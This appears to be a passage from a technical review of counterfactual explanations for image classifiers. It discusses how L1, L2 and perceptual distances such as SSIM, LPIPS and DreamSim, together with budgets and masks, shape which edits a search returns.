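Choosing a different exponent p does not fix this, as Sen and colleagues showed. They changed 288 red values in a photograph of a cat, either scattered at random or grouped around the eyes. Changing the same number of values by the same amount gives the same Lp distance for any given p, so if such a distance matched what people notice, they should notice both changes at the same strength. The 42 participants whose answers passed the attention checks noticed the scattered change at a median of 62 levels and the change around the eyes at 37.

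In their tests on a photograph of a macaw, people noticed a computed adversarial pattern at a median L2 distance of about 1,049, measured in grey levels, but noticed flattened contrast, a global change, only at about 4,402. An L2 limit strict enough to keep the adversarial pattern invisible would therefore also forbid a global change that most people could not see. Of the measures they tried, the Lp distance with p = 3 fitted people's answers best. Counterfactual searches usually use a p between 1 and 2, which penalizes faint changes spread over the whole picture more heavily.

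These are thresholds for noticing a change, which a counterfactual must exceed to be useful. There is less evidence about larger changes, but it agrees. Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar (2019), in *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples*, asked people to pick the altered images closest to an original. Participants largely agreed with one another, and their choices could differ from those based on L1 distance. *Variational Diffusion Auto-encoder* (2023) shows ImageNet photographs that are closer in L2 distance to an unrelated photograph than to an altered copy of themselves. Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, points out the opposite error: removing a few important edges can transform what people see while the Lp distance stays small.

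### How a search loses a global change

Suppose a classifier sorts street scenes into "day" and "night", and either of two edits would change its label for a given image from "day" to "night" with equal confidence. One edit darkens the whole picture by 30 levels, as at dusk. The other paints in a lit lamp of 12 by 12 pixels, changing every channel there by 0.5. The dusk edit has an L2 distance of 45.6 and an L1 distance of about 17,700, while the lamp edit has an L2 distance of 10.4 and an L1 distance of 216.

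With a hard budget of 12 in L2 or 400 in L1, the search can't return the dusk picture. Raising the L2 budget to 46 would allow it, but would also allow either changing every value in a 53 by 53 pixel patch by 0.5 or adding noise of 30 levels to every value in the image. It would also take the search far past the L2 distance of 3 that the robust ImageNet networks were trained to withstand. Boreiko and colleagues recommend larger budgets for images that need a significant change of colour or shape.

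The penalty form has no distance limit, but the dusk picture still has a higher total than the lamp. Both edits have the same classification loss, say 0.1, so their totals are 0.1 + 45.6λ for the dusk picture and 0.1 + 10.4λ for the lamp, and the lamp's is lower for every positive λ. Tuning the weight can't change this ranking when the smaller edit has an equal or lower loss. If the dusk picture had a lower loss, say 0.05, its total would fall below the lamp's once λ was less than about 0.0014, but at so small a weight it would also need a lower total than every other edit up to its own distance.

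Unless the classifier responds to the light in every part of the picture, there is always a counterfactual with the same loss as the dusk picture and a smaller distance from the original. Restoring the original value of any pixel that has no effect on the score reduces the distance without changing the loss. A search can continue until the picture is dark only where the classifier uses the darkness. The user might then see an oddly dark strip of sky over a sunlit street.

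Movement runs into another difficulty, because most searches change pixels in small steps. Take stripes 8 pixels wide and shift them by 8 pixels. Halfway through the real movement, the picture still has black and white stripes, shifted by 4 pixels. On the straight line between the two lists of pixel values, however, the halfway picture is plain grey, since every pixel is the average of black and white. The grey picture has an L2 distance of 194 from the original and the half-shifted stripes have 274, so an L2 term favours the grey one. (The L1 distance is 75,264 for both.)

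Hénaff and Simoncelli (2015), in *Geodesics of learned representations*, computed the shortest path in pixel space between a photograph and a slightly shifted copy. The result was a cross-fade, in which one image fades out while the other fades in and nothing moves. Paths computed using the features of a standard recognition network also produced double exposures for shifts of 8 pixels, rotations of 4 degrees and enlargements of 10%. The motion became convincing only after they replaced a step in the network that keeps the largest of several neighbouring values with a smoother average.

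*Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) later showed similar ghosts in pixel-space blends between pairs of ImageNet photographs. Zaher and colleagues found artefacts and blends midway between faces when they measured paths by pixel error, even though they used a generative model. A search could in principle follow the real movement a fraction of a pixel at a time, but neither the L2 term nor the classifier's gradient necessarily points that way. If the ghostly images in between don't raise the score for the target class, the search will probably go in another direction before it reaches the shifted image.

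A change in overall brightness does not cause this last problem, because halfway between a picture and a darker copy is a slightly less dark copy. But when the direction of the light changes, the shadows move, and the halfway picture has two faint shadows where a real scene would have one.

### The prior behind the penalty

Williams, Katakkar and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Distance Metrics for Counterfactual Explainability*, explain what an L2 penalty assumes by reading it as a probability. Suppose the classification loss is the negative logarithm of the target class's probability. Minimising

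L(x′) + λ · Σᵢ (x′ᵢ − xᵢ)²

then gives the same answer as maximising

p(y′ | x′) · exp(−λ · Σᵢ (x′ᵢ − xᵢ)²)

The second factor is, up to a constant, a Gaussian prior, which gives the relative likelihood of each altered image before taking the classifier into account. It is centred on the original image, and every value has a variance of 1/(2λ). The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, one for each value, so the prior treats all the pixels as independent. Williams and colleagues object that such a prior ties counterfactuals only to the original image and ignores how real data are distributed.

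The same step works for L1 as for the Gaussian case. A penalty of λ·Σᵢ|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| corresponds to a Laplace prior, which has a sharp peak at no change and longer tails than a Gaussian. Under this prior, most values stay nearly the same and a few change a lot, again independently of one another.

The Gaussian prior assumes that pixel values change independently, which is a very strong assumption about light. When a cloud covers the sun, all the pixels darken together, but the prior treats this as 150,528 independent changes that happen to agree. Suppose each value's change has a standard deviation of 0.1, or about 25 grey levels. Independent changes mostly cancel in the average, so the standard deviation of the picture's average brightness is 25.5 divided by the square root of 150,528 (about 388), or only 0.07 levels. A uniform shift of 10 levels is then some 150 standard deviations from the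 mean, although no single value has changed by an unusual amount.

### Letting pixels vary together

The obvious remedy is a prior in which pixels vary together. Williams and colleagues replace the L2 distance with the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for correlations in the data. If Σ is the covariance matrix (how strongly each pair of values varies together) and δ is the change, the squared distance is δᵀΣ⁻¹δ. If the values are independent and have equal variance, this is the squared L2 distance multiplied by a constant.

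A toy case that is not in their paper shows what this does to lighting. Let there be n values, each with variance 1, and let every pair have the same correlation ρ. Each row of Σ then contains one 1 and n − 1 copies of ρ, which add up to 1 + (n − 1)ρ. Multiplying Σ by a uniform shift therefore multiplies the shift by that number, and multiplying by Σ⁻¹ divides by it. A uniform shift of c has the squared distance

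n·c² under L2, and n·c² / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) with the correlations counted.

As n grows, the first expression grows without limit, while the second approaches c²/ρ. With 150,528 values and ρ = 0.5, the squared distance falls from 150,528c² to about 2c². Even a correlation of 0.01 reduces the squared distance by a factor of about 1,500.

The same formula gives the distances for the lamp and the stripes. In the last column, ρ is 0.5.

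| Change | Squared L2 distance | Squared distance with correlated pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Darkening everything by 30 levels | 2,083 | 0.03 |
| Painting the 12 × 12 lamp | 108 | 215 |
| Shifting one-pixel stripes by one pixel | 150,528 | 301,056 |

Darkening now has a far smaller penalty than the lamp, so a search would return the dusk picture. But the penalty for the shifted stripes has doubled, because half the values rise and half fall, and under the correlated prior values are more likely to change in the same direction. In general, the squared distance for a change that sums to zero is divided by 1 − ρ. The remedy therefore works for changes in overall lighting but makes the problem worse for changes in viewpoint.

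A pixel-wise distance penalty can also favor a lighting change and hide the feature the classifier mainly depends on. Darkening the whole picture by half the full scale has a squared distance of only 0.5. If the classifier depends mainly on lamps but also labels very dark pictures "night", the search returns a very dark picture without a lamp.

In real photographs, the correlation between two pixels depends on where they are, so a single ρ is too crude. One could count only neighbours, as Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada did by reducing the penalty when adjacent pixels change in the same direction. Williams and colleagues estimated the whole covariance matrix from the data. They also measured distance from a point between the original and the average of the data, where α sets how close that point is to the original.

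Williams and colleagues tested their distance on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 28 by 28 greyscale pictures of clothes. When turning a bag into a T-shirt, the L2 search produced a noisy outline of sleeves, while their distance produced clear sleeves. The classifier labelled both images as T-shirts with 99% confidence. This supports using correlations to get realistic shapes, but only the algebra supports the claim about lighting. The method is also hard to scale, because a covariance matrix has about 615,000 entries for 784 values and about 23 billion for 150,528 values. For complex images, they suggest putting the prior on the latent space of a generative model instead.

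### Whether minimality should exclude lighting

A defender of pixel distances can argue that a counterfactual should leave the lighting alone, since by definition it changes as little as possible and darkening a picture changes every pixel value. If the street classifier ignores overall brightness, this is correct, and the closeness term rightly removes the darkening. A picture with both a lamp and a darker street would suggest that the darkness mattered, just as the unnecessary change of gender misled the loan applicant in Freiesleben's example.

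If the classifier relies on brightness, the reply fails. The lamp is still a correct answer, since painting it does change the label, but the user doesn't learn that the same street at dusk would also be labeled "night". They may then spend time collecting training pictures with lamps when the more common error comes from the weather.

The definition also leaves open what counts as a small change. Changing the scene to dusk is a single edit, but it changes 150,528 pixel values. *Counterfactual Image Editing* (2024) distinguishes sparsity from proximity, two requirements that usually go under the same name. Rotating an image by 180 degrees counts as sparse because it preserves almost all the image's features, but it fails proximity because the individual pixels change. Someone who wants the smallest change to the scene can't get it by minimising the change to the pixels.

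An L2 search can still return a change of lighting. If a linear classifier gives every pixel value the same weight, its score depends only on the average brightness. The closest L2 counterfactual is then a uniform shift in brightness, which shows the user exactly what the classifier relies on. The L2 penalty hides a classifier's reliance on lighting when another change with a smaller L2 distance leads to the same label. In a large network, such a change is likely to exist.

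People don't always prefer the smallest change. Williams and colleagues asked crowd workers to compare explanations for decisions based on tabular data. In 430 comparisons about credit, the main reason for the choice was that the explanation had more detail in 28 of the written justifications, and that it made fewer changes in only 2. On a synthetic medical data set, though, people preferred the method that makes minimal changes over one that picks real records. The survey results are therefore inconclusive, and none of the comparisons involved images.

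The defender's reply works only if the classifier ignores lighting and viewpoint. That shouldn't be assumed, because Borji lists weak invariance to translation, rotation and scaling among the known limits of deep networks. People often run a counterfactual search because they don't know what the classifier relies on, and a pixel-wise penalty makes the search much less likely to reveal a reliance on lighting or camera angle.

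## Choosing a norm, a budget and a mask

Searches over pixels find real faults in classifiers when a small distance is enough to expose them. The result depends largely on the norm (the exponent p), the budget or weight, and a mask that limits which pixels may change. Researchers have mostly set all three by looking at sample images, so a value copied from a paper may not suit another classifier.

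### Three norms on one robust classifier

Boreiko and colleagues ran the same kind of search with L1, L1.5 and L2 on one network. They started with a ResNet-50 that was already robust to L2 changes and trained it for three more passes through the data to make it also withstand L1 changes and small changes to every value at once. This raised its accuracy under an L1 attack of size 255 from 13.0% to 25.5%.

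They chose budgets of 400 for L1, 50 for L1.5 and 12 for L2 so that the network usually became confident and the changes were visible. The L1.5 and L2 budgets allow a similar amount of change, since images made with the L1.5 budget had an average L2 distance of 11.0. They don't report this distance for L1. When one example image of a Samoyed was turned into a Pomeranian, the L1 search reached a confidence of only 0.33, against 0.94 for L1.5 and 0.99 for L2, so L1 may have done badly partly because its budget was tighter.

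The usual search, projected gradient descent, takes a step along the gradient and then moves to the nearest image within the budget. A program can find that image quickly for L1 and L2, but not for L1.5. Boreiko and colleagues therefore adapted the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, which doesn't need this projection. At each step, it computes the image within the budget that would be best if the network were linear, then moves part of the way towards it. The result stays within the budget because every image on the straight line between two allowed images is also allowed. The steps get shorter as the search goes on, and shorten faster when progress stalls. Each search ran for 75 steps from each of five random starting points, and the program kept the image with the highest confidence.

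| | L1, budget 400 | L1.5, budget 50 | L2, budget 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FID, average of two tests | 22.6 | 14.8 | 15.5 |
| Overlap of changed pixels with the object | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| People found the image realistic | 23.5% | 38.2% | 33.8% |
| People saw meaningful features of the target class | 37.5% | 63.1% | 64.0% |
| People found the change subtle but understandable | 34.7% | 49.1% | 41.5% |

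FID favours methods that change little, so Boreiko and colleagues averaged it over two sets of images: 10,000 ordinary test images, and unusual images that a search has to alter noticeably to score well. After the extra training, L1.5 came out slightly ahead of L2. Before it, L2 was ahead on the same network, with 15.6 against 16.4 for L1.5 (lower is better). Whether L1.5 or L2 gives more lifelike images therefore seems to depend on the changes the classifier has learned to withstand, and the difference is small either way. L1 came last on both networks.

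The overlap score uses 2,048 images in which another data set marks the outline of a single object. It takes the most strongly changed pixels that together account for 95% of the total change, then divides the area they share with the object by the area covered by either. L1 scores low because it changes too few pixels to cover the object, not because its changes miss it. In the Samoyed picture, its changes lay on average 0.04 pixels from the dog, compared with 2.85 for L1.5 and 77.8 for L2. The score is higher when a method changes the whole object, which isn't what a user wants if the classifier responds to an ear.

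The last three rows report the judgments of 18 machine-learning researchers who did not work on counterfactuals. For each of 94 images, they saw all three versions and could tick any number of them for each property. L1.5 and L2 did equally well on meaningful features (p = 0.6), but L1.5 did better on realism (p = 0.02) and subtlety (p = 0.00005). The test behind these p-values treats every answer as independent, although the same 18 people judged the same images throughout, so the result for realism is weaker than its p-value suggests. The evidence against L1 at this budget is much stronger than the evidence for L1.5 over L2.

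### Watermarks, cages and a soccer ball

A robust network's counterfactuals for the apple class "granny smith" kept showing marks that looked like text. Boreiko and colleagues found watermarks on 90 of the class's 1,300 training images, 53 of them from the picture agency iStockphoto. When they added an imitation of the iStockphoto watermark to the test images, the share of the robust network's "granny smith" predictions that were correct fell from 61.1% to 43.8%. Ordinary networks had the same fault. The share fell from 90.3% to 53.2% for a ResNet-50, and from 90.3% to 68.3% for a more accurate network trained on a much larger dataset.

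When the target class was "white shark", the search often produced a grid, while for "tiger shark" it produced a shark. Many training photographs of white sharks include the bars of a diver's cage. For "tench", a fish that anglers like to hold up to the camera, the search added fingers and faces.

The L2 search also exposed all three faults, so the choice between L1.5 and L2 made little difference for finding them. The L1 images had too many artefacts to be useful. All three faults are textures or objects that fit into part of a picture, and these budgets allow that kind of change.

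The search often fails when the target class looks very different. Boreiko and colleagues could not turn a soccer ball into a tennis ball even with an L1.5 budget of 100, twice the usual one. The network's confidence stayed below 80%, whereas successful counterfactuals typically reach 97% or more. Even the doubled budget was too small to recolour the ball. Turning a white pixel pure yellow means lowering its blue value from 1 to 0, and the budget allows 1,000 such changes, enough for a patch about 32 by 32 pixels. A ball half as wide as the picture covers nearly 10,000 pixels, and each black one needs two changes. In another case, the search could not fit a crutch into a harbour scene and produced a faint one over a flagpole.

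Boreiko and colleagues picked their targets from small groups of related classes in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. This helps, but the two balls came from the same group. Boreiko and colleagues also suggest letting users watch the image change as the budget grows, which shows when a target can't be reached.

### An attack through a diffusion filter

A robust classifier makes these searches possible, but most classifiers in use aren't robust. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, left the classifier as it was and put a diffusion model in front of it. Their method, called ACE, minimises

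L(F(x′)) + λ · d(x, x′)

where F is a filter that adds a little noise to the altered image and removes it again with the diffusion model. The classifier receives only the filtered image. Faint adversarial patterns mostly disappear along with the noise, so the search gains little by adding them. The program works out the gradient back through the denoising steps and changes x′ accordingly, 50 times in all. The filter uses only five denoising steps, out of 50 for small face photographs and out of 25 for ImageNet, so it leaves the overall structure of the picture in place.

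The result still has unwanted changes, because the diffusion model may alter the hair while the search is working on the mouth. A second stage removes them:

1. The program measures how much each pixel has changed and divides by the largest change in the picture.
2. It widens the changed areas with a square of 15 by 15 pixels and keeps those above a threshold, usually 0.15. These areas form the mask.
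3. It adds noise to the altered image and denoises it again, replacing everything outside the mask with an equally noisy copy of the original at each step. This is inpainting, a technique for filling in missing parts of a picture.

The finished counterfactual is identical to the original outside the mask. On face photographs, the second stage reduced the average number of changed facial attributes from 3.48 to 2.94 when the target was a smile, and the flip rate stayed at 99.8% or higher.

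The threshold can undo a lighting change when another edit is much larger. A uniform darkening on its own would pass, since every pixel then has the largest change. But if a search darkens a street by 10 levels and also paints in a lamp with changes of 0.5 (127.5 levels), the darkening is only 8% of the largest change, and the second stage restores daylight everywhere except around the lamp.

Jeanneret and colleagues tried both L1 and L2 as d and concluded that the better choice depends on the attribute, since a smile involves small regions of the face and age shows across much of it. L1 gave the most local edits but produced more unnatural artefacts for age, while L2 gave broader edits. They based their conclusion mainly on looking at the images. Their scores are less clear. L1 had the better FID for both attributes, but on the smaller face photographs L2 changed fewer attributes, even though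 its edits were broader.

Many of the method's counterfactuals from "young" to "old" added a frown, so the researchers photographed someone before and after frowning and found that the classifier's output changed.

### Why the flip rates do not settle the norm

Jeanneret and colleagues ran ACE on three pairs of similar animals from ImageNet, using an ordinary ResNet-50. A separate network scored how similar each counterfactual was to the original image, with higher scores meaning more similar.

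| Pair | Flip rate, L1 | Flip rate, L2 | Similarity, L1 | Similarity, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra and sorrel horse | 47% | 81% | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Cheetah and cougar | 77% | 95% | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Egyptian and Persian cat | 85% | 97% | 0.85 | 0.78 |

L2 flipped the label more often than L1 for every pair. L1 may well block changes such as removing a zebra's stripes, but the difference could also come from the penalty weight λ. According to the supplement, the researchers set λ by visual inspection, using 0.001 for L1 and 0.1 for L2.

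These two weights can't be compared directly. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the L2 distance isn't squared, changing every value in a 256 by 256 picture by 0.01 adds 1.97 to the objective under L1 and 0.44 under L2. Changing 400 values by 0.5 adds 0.2 under L1 and 1.0 under L2. So the L1 setting penalises widespread faint changes more and the L2 setting penalises strong local ones more, and no ratio between the weights would make the penalties equal for both kinds of change. The L1 copies also stayed closer to the originals for all three pairs, as they would under a heavier penalty. The flip rates therefore compare two settings of ACE and do not isolate the effect of the norm.

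On faces, the order is reversed. *MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) lists flip rates for ACE of 97.6% with L1 and 84.3% with L2 for smiles, and 96.2% and 77.5% for age. Jeanneret and colleagues report a success rate of 95% or more for their main experiments. One of their tables gives 99.35% for age, in a row whose other scores match the L2 version. That is more than 20 points above the L2 rate for age in *MaskDiME*, a larger difference than the one between the norms for two of the three animal pairs.

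### Normalised gradients and half-noised images

Weights are even harder to set when the closeness term steers a diffusion model during denoising. When Boreiko and colleagues used an L1.5 penalty this way, the best weight was 0.2 for turning a cougar into a cheetah and 0.025 for turning a fig into a pineapple. No weight they tried worked well for turning a coral reef into a valley.

Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, found settings that work across images. At each denoising step, they estimate the clean image and compute two gradients, one that raises the probability of the target class and one for the L1 distance from the original. They divide each gradient by its own length before combining them:

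0.1 · g_class/‖g_class‖ − 0.15 · g_distance/‖g_distance‖

The result is then scaled to the size of the diffusion model's prediction. The pull towards the original is 1.5 times as long as the push towards the target class, whatever the image or classifier. The effective weight therefore changes at every step, so the 0.15 is no longer a weight λ in a fixed objective.

The push can still be stronger than the pull at some pixels because the two are spread differently. The L1 gradient has the same size for every value that differs from the original, regardless of how much it differs. Suppose all n values differ a little, as they usually do after denoising. The pull on each is then 0.15/√n. If the classifier's gradient is spread evenly over k values, the push on each of them is 0.1/√k, which is stronger than the pull only when k is less than about 44% of n. A push concentrated on an animal's coat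 is therefore stronger than the pull there, while a push to darken the whole picture evenly is weaker at every pixel. This calculation ignores how the gradients change as they pass through the diffusion model, but it shows that L1 still favours local edits after normalisation.

Starting from a partly noised original also keeps the copy close to it. Augustin and colleagues add noise only up to the midpoint of a 200-step process. They compared this with starts at a quarter and three quarters of the way, and the midpoint best balanced closeness, realism and visible features of the target class.

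The diffusion images are far from the originals by the standards of a pixel budget. Their average L2 distance was 48 and their average L1 distance 12,799, compared with 26 and 5,139 for the search of Boreiko and colleagues at an L1.5 budget of 150. In a study with 20 people, 62.0% of the diffusion images showed meaningful features of the target class, against 48.4% for the older method, though people found the older method's changes subtle more often (50.6% against 45.0%). The diffusion images' average L2 distance is slightly larger than that of the dusk edit in the street scene (45.6), so a method can allow a distance as large as a lighting change requires and still be set up to favour other edits.

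For ordinary classifiers, Augustin and colleagues also rotate the gradient of a robust network until it lies within 30 degrees of the gradient of the classifier they want to explain. When the limit was 15 degrees or less, features of the target class often failed to appear. The resulting images therefore partly reflect the robust network. Images made this way for two newer ordinary networks no longer contained text for "granny smith", possibly because those networks were first trained on a larger version of ImageNet. A fault found in a robust network still has to be tested on the classifier in use.

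### Limits outside the distance term

A user who suspects that the L1 penalty is keeping a lighting change out of the counterfactual might remove the penalty or try another distance. In many recent methods, this may not be enough for the change to appear, because other parts of the search also keep the counterfactual close to the original image.

A mask can make some edits impossible, whatever the distance term. Guo and colleagues allow changes only to the pixels with the strongest classifier gradients, the top 5% for smiles and the top 10% for most other targets, and widen the selected areas slightly. If 5% of a picture may change, its average brightness can move by at most 5% of the scale, or about 13 levels out of 255, even if every selected pixel goes from white to black. The dusk edit needed a change of 30 levels across the whole picture, so it is impossible under such a mask. Moving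 the camera is impossible too, unless almost everything that moves lies inside the mask.

Their search uses an L1 penalty with a weight of 0.05 and a perceptual loss, which compares features of the two images computed by a network. In the smile test, the search flipped the label of every face both with and without the mask. With the penalties unchanged, adding the mask reduced the average number of facial attributes changed from 5.71 to 2.78 and the FID from 15.94 to 0.71. On the three animal pairs, the masked search had flip rates of 99.7% to 100%, so a tight mask need not make the label harder to change.

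*FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a perceptual loss and a small penalty on abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, but no L1 penalty. Its mask selects the top 5% of pixels for smiles, 12% for age and 20% for a chest X-ray task, then keeps only the largest connected area. In the X-ray task, where the search has to remove a pacemaker that the classifier uses as a shortcut, *FiRe* had an average L1 distance of 0.049 per value, the lowest of the six methods compared. The method of Guo and colleagues, which does include an L1 penalty, had a distance of 0.053. Without the mask, *FiRe*'s edits in the smile test spread beyond the mouth, and the number of changed attributes rose from 1.44 to 2.95.

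The noise level is a less obvious limit. Noise hides fine detail first, because it averages out over large areas. If each value receives random noise with a standard deviation of half the scale, the average over a region of 100 by 100 pixels typically shifts by only about 1.3 grey levels. The overall brightness and the positions of large objects therefore remain readable, and the diffusion model tends to restore them unless the guidance pushes against it. Zeng and colleagues mixed the original with different shares of noise and measured the effect on smiles:

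| Share of noise | Flip rate | FID |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 87.3% | 5.37 |
| 0.4 | 99.9% | 1.98 |
| 0.6 | 99.9% | 8.14 |
| 0.8 | 99.9% | 12.6 |

At 0.2, more than a tenth of the searches failed even for a change as small as a smile. The experiment didn't test changes of lighting, so the table doesn't show how much noise they would need.

Stopping early keeps the copy close as well. Zeng and colleagues stop the search once the target class reaches a probability of 0.85. When they let the search continue, the flip rate stayed the same but the average number of changed attributes rose from 1.22 to 1.42. ACE also limits the change, because it takes 50 steps and no value can move further than 50 times the step size.

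Several newer methods combine a pixel penalty with a mask. *SCE-LITE-HQ* (2026) keeps L1 and L2 penalties but notes that they cannot enforce spatially local edits. At each step, it therefore compares the current estimate with the original image, smooths the differences and restores the original wherever they are small. Oueslati and colleagues compute a mask from gradients during a single denoising run. The smooth counterfactual explorer of Bender and colleagues keeps L1 and applies inpainting at every step.

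Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and Sadlej (2024), in *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint*, argue that such limits should be explicit. They say that when edits are scattered over a picture, people can't draw firm conclusions from it and may see what they already believed. Their method changes only a region fixed in advance, which users can draw themselves. A successful search shows that changes inside this region are enough to change the label. This is a good way to test a suspicion about a mouth or a traffic light, but it doesn't help with the direction of the lighting, which has no region of its own. A user who draws a region around the mouth also excludes the background from the test.

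### A procedure for the three settings

The published results support a fairly simple order of work, though nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. Pick a target class that resembles the original, and decide beforehand which changes should be possible. If lighting or viewpoint is among them, don't use a mask that covers only a small share of the picture.
2. For a search directly in pixels, use a robust classifier and start with L1.5. With a diffusion model, try L1 for a feature as small as a smile and L2 for one as broad as age.
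3. Run a series of budgets, such as 50, 75, 100 and 150 for L1.5 on ImageNet, and keep the smallest that gives a confidence of 0.9. If none does, treat the target as out of reach and don't interpret the picture.
4. In the penalty form, tune λ separately for each norm until the flip rates match on the same few dozen images, then compare the edits. Equal values of λ mean nothing across norms.
5. Run the search without a mask first. Then add one, starting with a generous share of the pixels, and reduce it only while the flip rate holds. If the unmasked edits cover the background, look at them before removing them, since the classifier may be using the background.
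6. Try at least two noise levels and keep a record of the level, the mask, the stopping rule and the number of steps along with the norm and its weight. Someone who later replaces the distance will need to know which other limits are still in force.

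## Replacing the pixel distance with a perceptual one

Researchers design or train perceptual distances to match human judgments of how similar two images look. Such a distance can replace L1 or L2 as d(x, x′) in either form of the search. The three described here, SSIM, LPIPS and DreamSim, all give a smaller penalty than L1 or L2 to some changes that people barely notice, but none of them gives a small penalty to changes in lighting and viewpoint in general.

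### SSIM compares small windows

The structural similarity index (SSIM) dates from 2004. A program slides a small window, often 11 by 11 pixels, over both images and compares the values at the same position. *Text to Image Generation and Editing* (2025) describes the comparison as a combination of brightness, contrast and structure. Let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of the window in the original, μ′ and σ′ those in the altered copy, and cov the covariance, which is positive when the same pixels are light in both. Then

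brightness: l = (2μμ′ + C₁) / (μ² + μ′² + C₁)

contrast: c = (2σσ′ + C₂) / (σ² + σ′² + C₂)

structure: s = (cov + C₃) / (σσ′ + C₃)

SSIM = l · c · s

The constants keep the fractions stable in very dark or flat windows. For pixel values from 0 to 1, the usual choices are 0.0001, 0.0009 and 0.00045. Identical windows score 1. The image's score is the average over all windows, and 1 − SSIM serves as a distance.

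Take a grey picture of 224 by 224 pixels in which every window has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The formulas give these distances:

| Change | L2 | 1 − SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Faint noise of 0.0033 on every value | 1.29 | 0.0005 |
| Painting the 12 × 12 lamp | 10.4 | about 0.01 |
| Halving the contrast in every window | 19.4 | 0.19 |
| Darkening everything by 30 levels | 45.6 | 0.035 |

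Halving the contrast, which is roughly what blur does to fine detail, gives less than half the L2 distance of the darkening but more than five times its SSIM distance. SSIM therefore penalizes mild darkening less than blur, while L2 penalizes it more.

Under SSIM, the distance for the lamp is still smaller than the distance for dusk, by a factor of about 3.5 (4.4 under L2). The lamp affects only about 1% of the windows, so even if the similarity falls to zero in all of them, the average drops by only 0.01. Averaging over positions gives small edits low distances, much as summing over pixels does, and a search with SSIM would still return the lamp.

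Darkening also carries a large penalty in some windows. In a window with a mean of 0.2, losing 30 levels adds a penalty of 0.30, whereas halving the light in the scene adds around 0.09 at almost any brightness.

Movement still incurs a very large penalty. When one-pixel stripes shift by one pixel, the correlation in every window becomes −1 and the distance reaches its maximum of 2. A multi-scale version, MS-SSIM, repeats the comparison on shrunken copies of the images, but *How to Evaluate Semantic Communications for Images with ViTScore Metric?* (2023) says that both versions fail on rotation and translation.

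### LPIPS compares network activations

LPIPS, short for learned perceptual image patch similarity, uses a network that has learned to recognise objects. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, run both images through the network and keep the activations of several layers. At each position in a layer, the activations form a list with one number per channel, where a channel is one kind of feature the layer detects. They scale each list to length 1, subtract one image's list from the other's, multiply each channel's difference by a learned weight, and add up the squares:

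d(x, x′) = Σ_l 1/(H_l · W_l) · Σ_(i,j) ‖w_l ⊙ (a_l(i,j) − a′_l(i,j))‖²

Here a_l(i,j) is the scaled list at position (i,j) of layer l, H_l and W_l are the height and width of that layer, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The formula averages the sum over positions and then adds the results across layers. Using the VGG network requires learning 1,472 weights, one per channel.

The weights come from human choices. People saw a patch of 64 by 64 pixels with two distorted copies and picked the copy that looked closer to the original. Across six test sets, people agreed with one another 73.9% of the time. SSIM matched their choices no better than L2 did, at 63.1% against 63.2%. The features of three ordinary recognition networks scored between 67.0% and 68.9% before any weights were learned. Learning the weights added between 0.3 and 1.5 points on the outputs of real image-processing software.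 Retraining the whole network on human choices gave worse results on those outputs.

Small shifts do increase the distance much less. In *An Unsupervised Information-Theoretic Perceptual Quality Metric* (2020), moving the originals in this data set sideways by 3 pixels lowered agreement with people's choices by 11.1 percentage points for MS-SSIM and by 0.3 for LPIPS. LPIPS did less well on a second test, of whether two patches look identical. There a 2-pixel shift lowered its score by 3.3 points with learned weights and 7.0 without, compared with 17.6 for MS-SSIM. *Shift-tolerant Perceptual Similarity Metric* (2022) describes changes to the network that reduce the remaining sensitivity to shifts.

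Blur becomes more expensive. Zhang and colleagues use it as their example of a change that people notice easily but that has a small L2 distance. (*E-LPIPS* lists slight blur among the changes that L2 overstates. Both can be true, since blur moves pixel values a lot in a finely textured picture and hardly at all in a soft one.)

The formula gives some reason to expect a smaller penalty for changes in brightness. If dimming multiplied all the activations at a position by the same factor, scaling the list to length 1 would cancel that factor. Real networks only approximate this, and the measurements are not encouraging. *Semantic Similarity Score for Measuring Visual Similarity at Semantic Level* (2024) shows that LPIPS scores vary widely under colour filters and small movements that leave the content recognisable. In tests by Alabau-Bosque and colleagues, pixel-wise error came closer to human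 thresholds for the colour of the light than most perceptual measures did.

A large change of viewpoint still produces a large LPIPS distance because LPIPS compares features at the same position in both images. For a 224 by 224 picture, the last VGG layer that LPIPS uses is a grid of 14 by 14 cells, each 16 pixels apart. A shift of 2 pixels is an eighth of a cell, so the features change little. A shift of 40 pixels is two and a half cells, so LPIPS may end up comparing, for example, a car with the road beside it.

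Rotation has the same effect. *Identifying and Mitigating Flaws of Deep Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2022) tested rotations in steps of 22.5 degrees up to 90, and one of 180. Feature distances that compare position by position failed in slightly less than half the cases, about as many as pixel-wise distances did. Versions that ignore where a feature occurs passed in almost all of them. But in a counterfactual search, these versions would barely penalize moving an object to the other side of the picture.

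### DreamSim compares whole images

DreamSim produces one list of numbers for each image and has no grid to compare. Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023), in *DreamSim*, join the outputs of three large pretrained image networks (DINO, CLIP and OpenCLIP) into a single list f(x) and measure the angle between two such lists:

d(x, x′) = 1 − cos(f(x), f(x′))

They then adjusted about 0.67% of each network's parameters to fit human judgements of similarity. The image generator Stable Diffusion produced the training images in sets of three, each set from one short prompt, such as "An image of a" followed by a category. The pictures in a set differ in, for example, pose, perspective, colour and the number of objects. People chose which of two pictures was closer to the third, and the researchers kept only the 20,019 sets with at least six votes, all in agreement.

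DreamSim matched 96.16% of these choices, while DINO without the adjustment matched about 90%. These figures aren't comparable to the 73.9% ceiling for the LPIPS patches, because the DreamSim data exclude every case where people disagreed.

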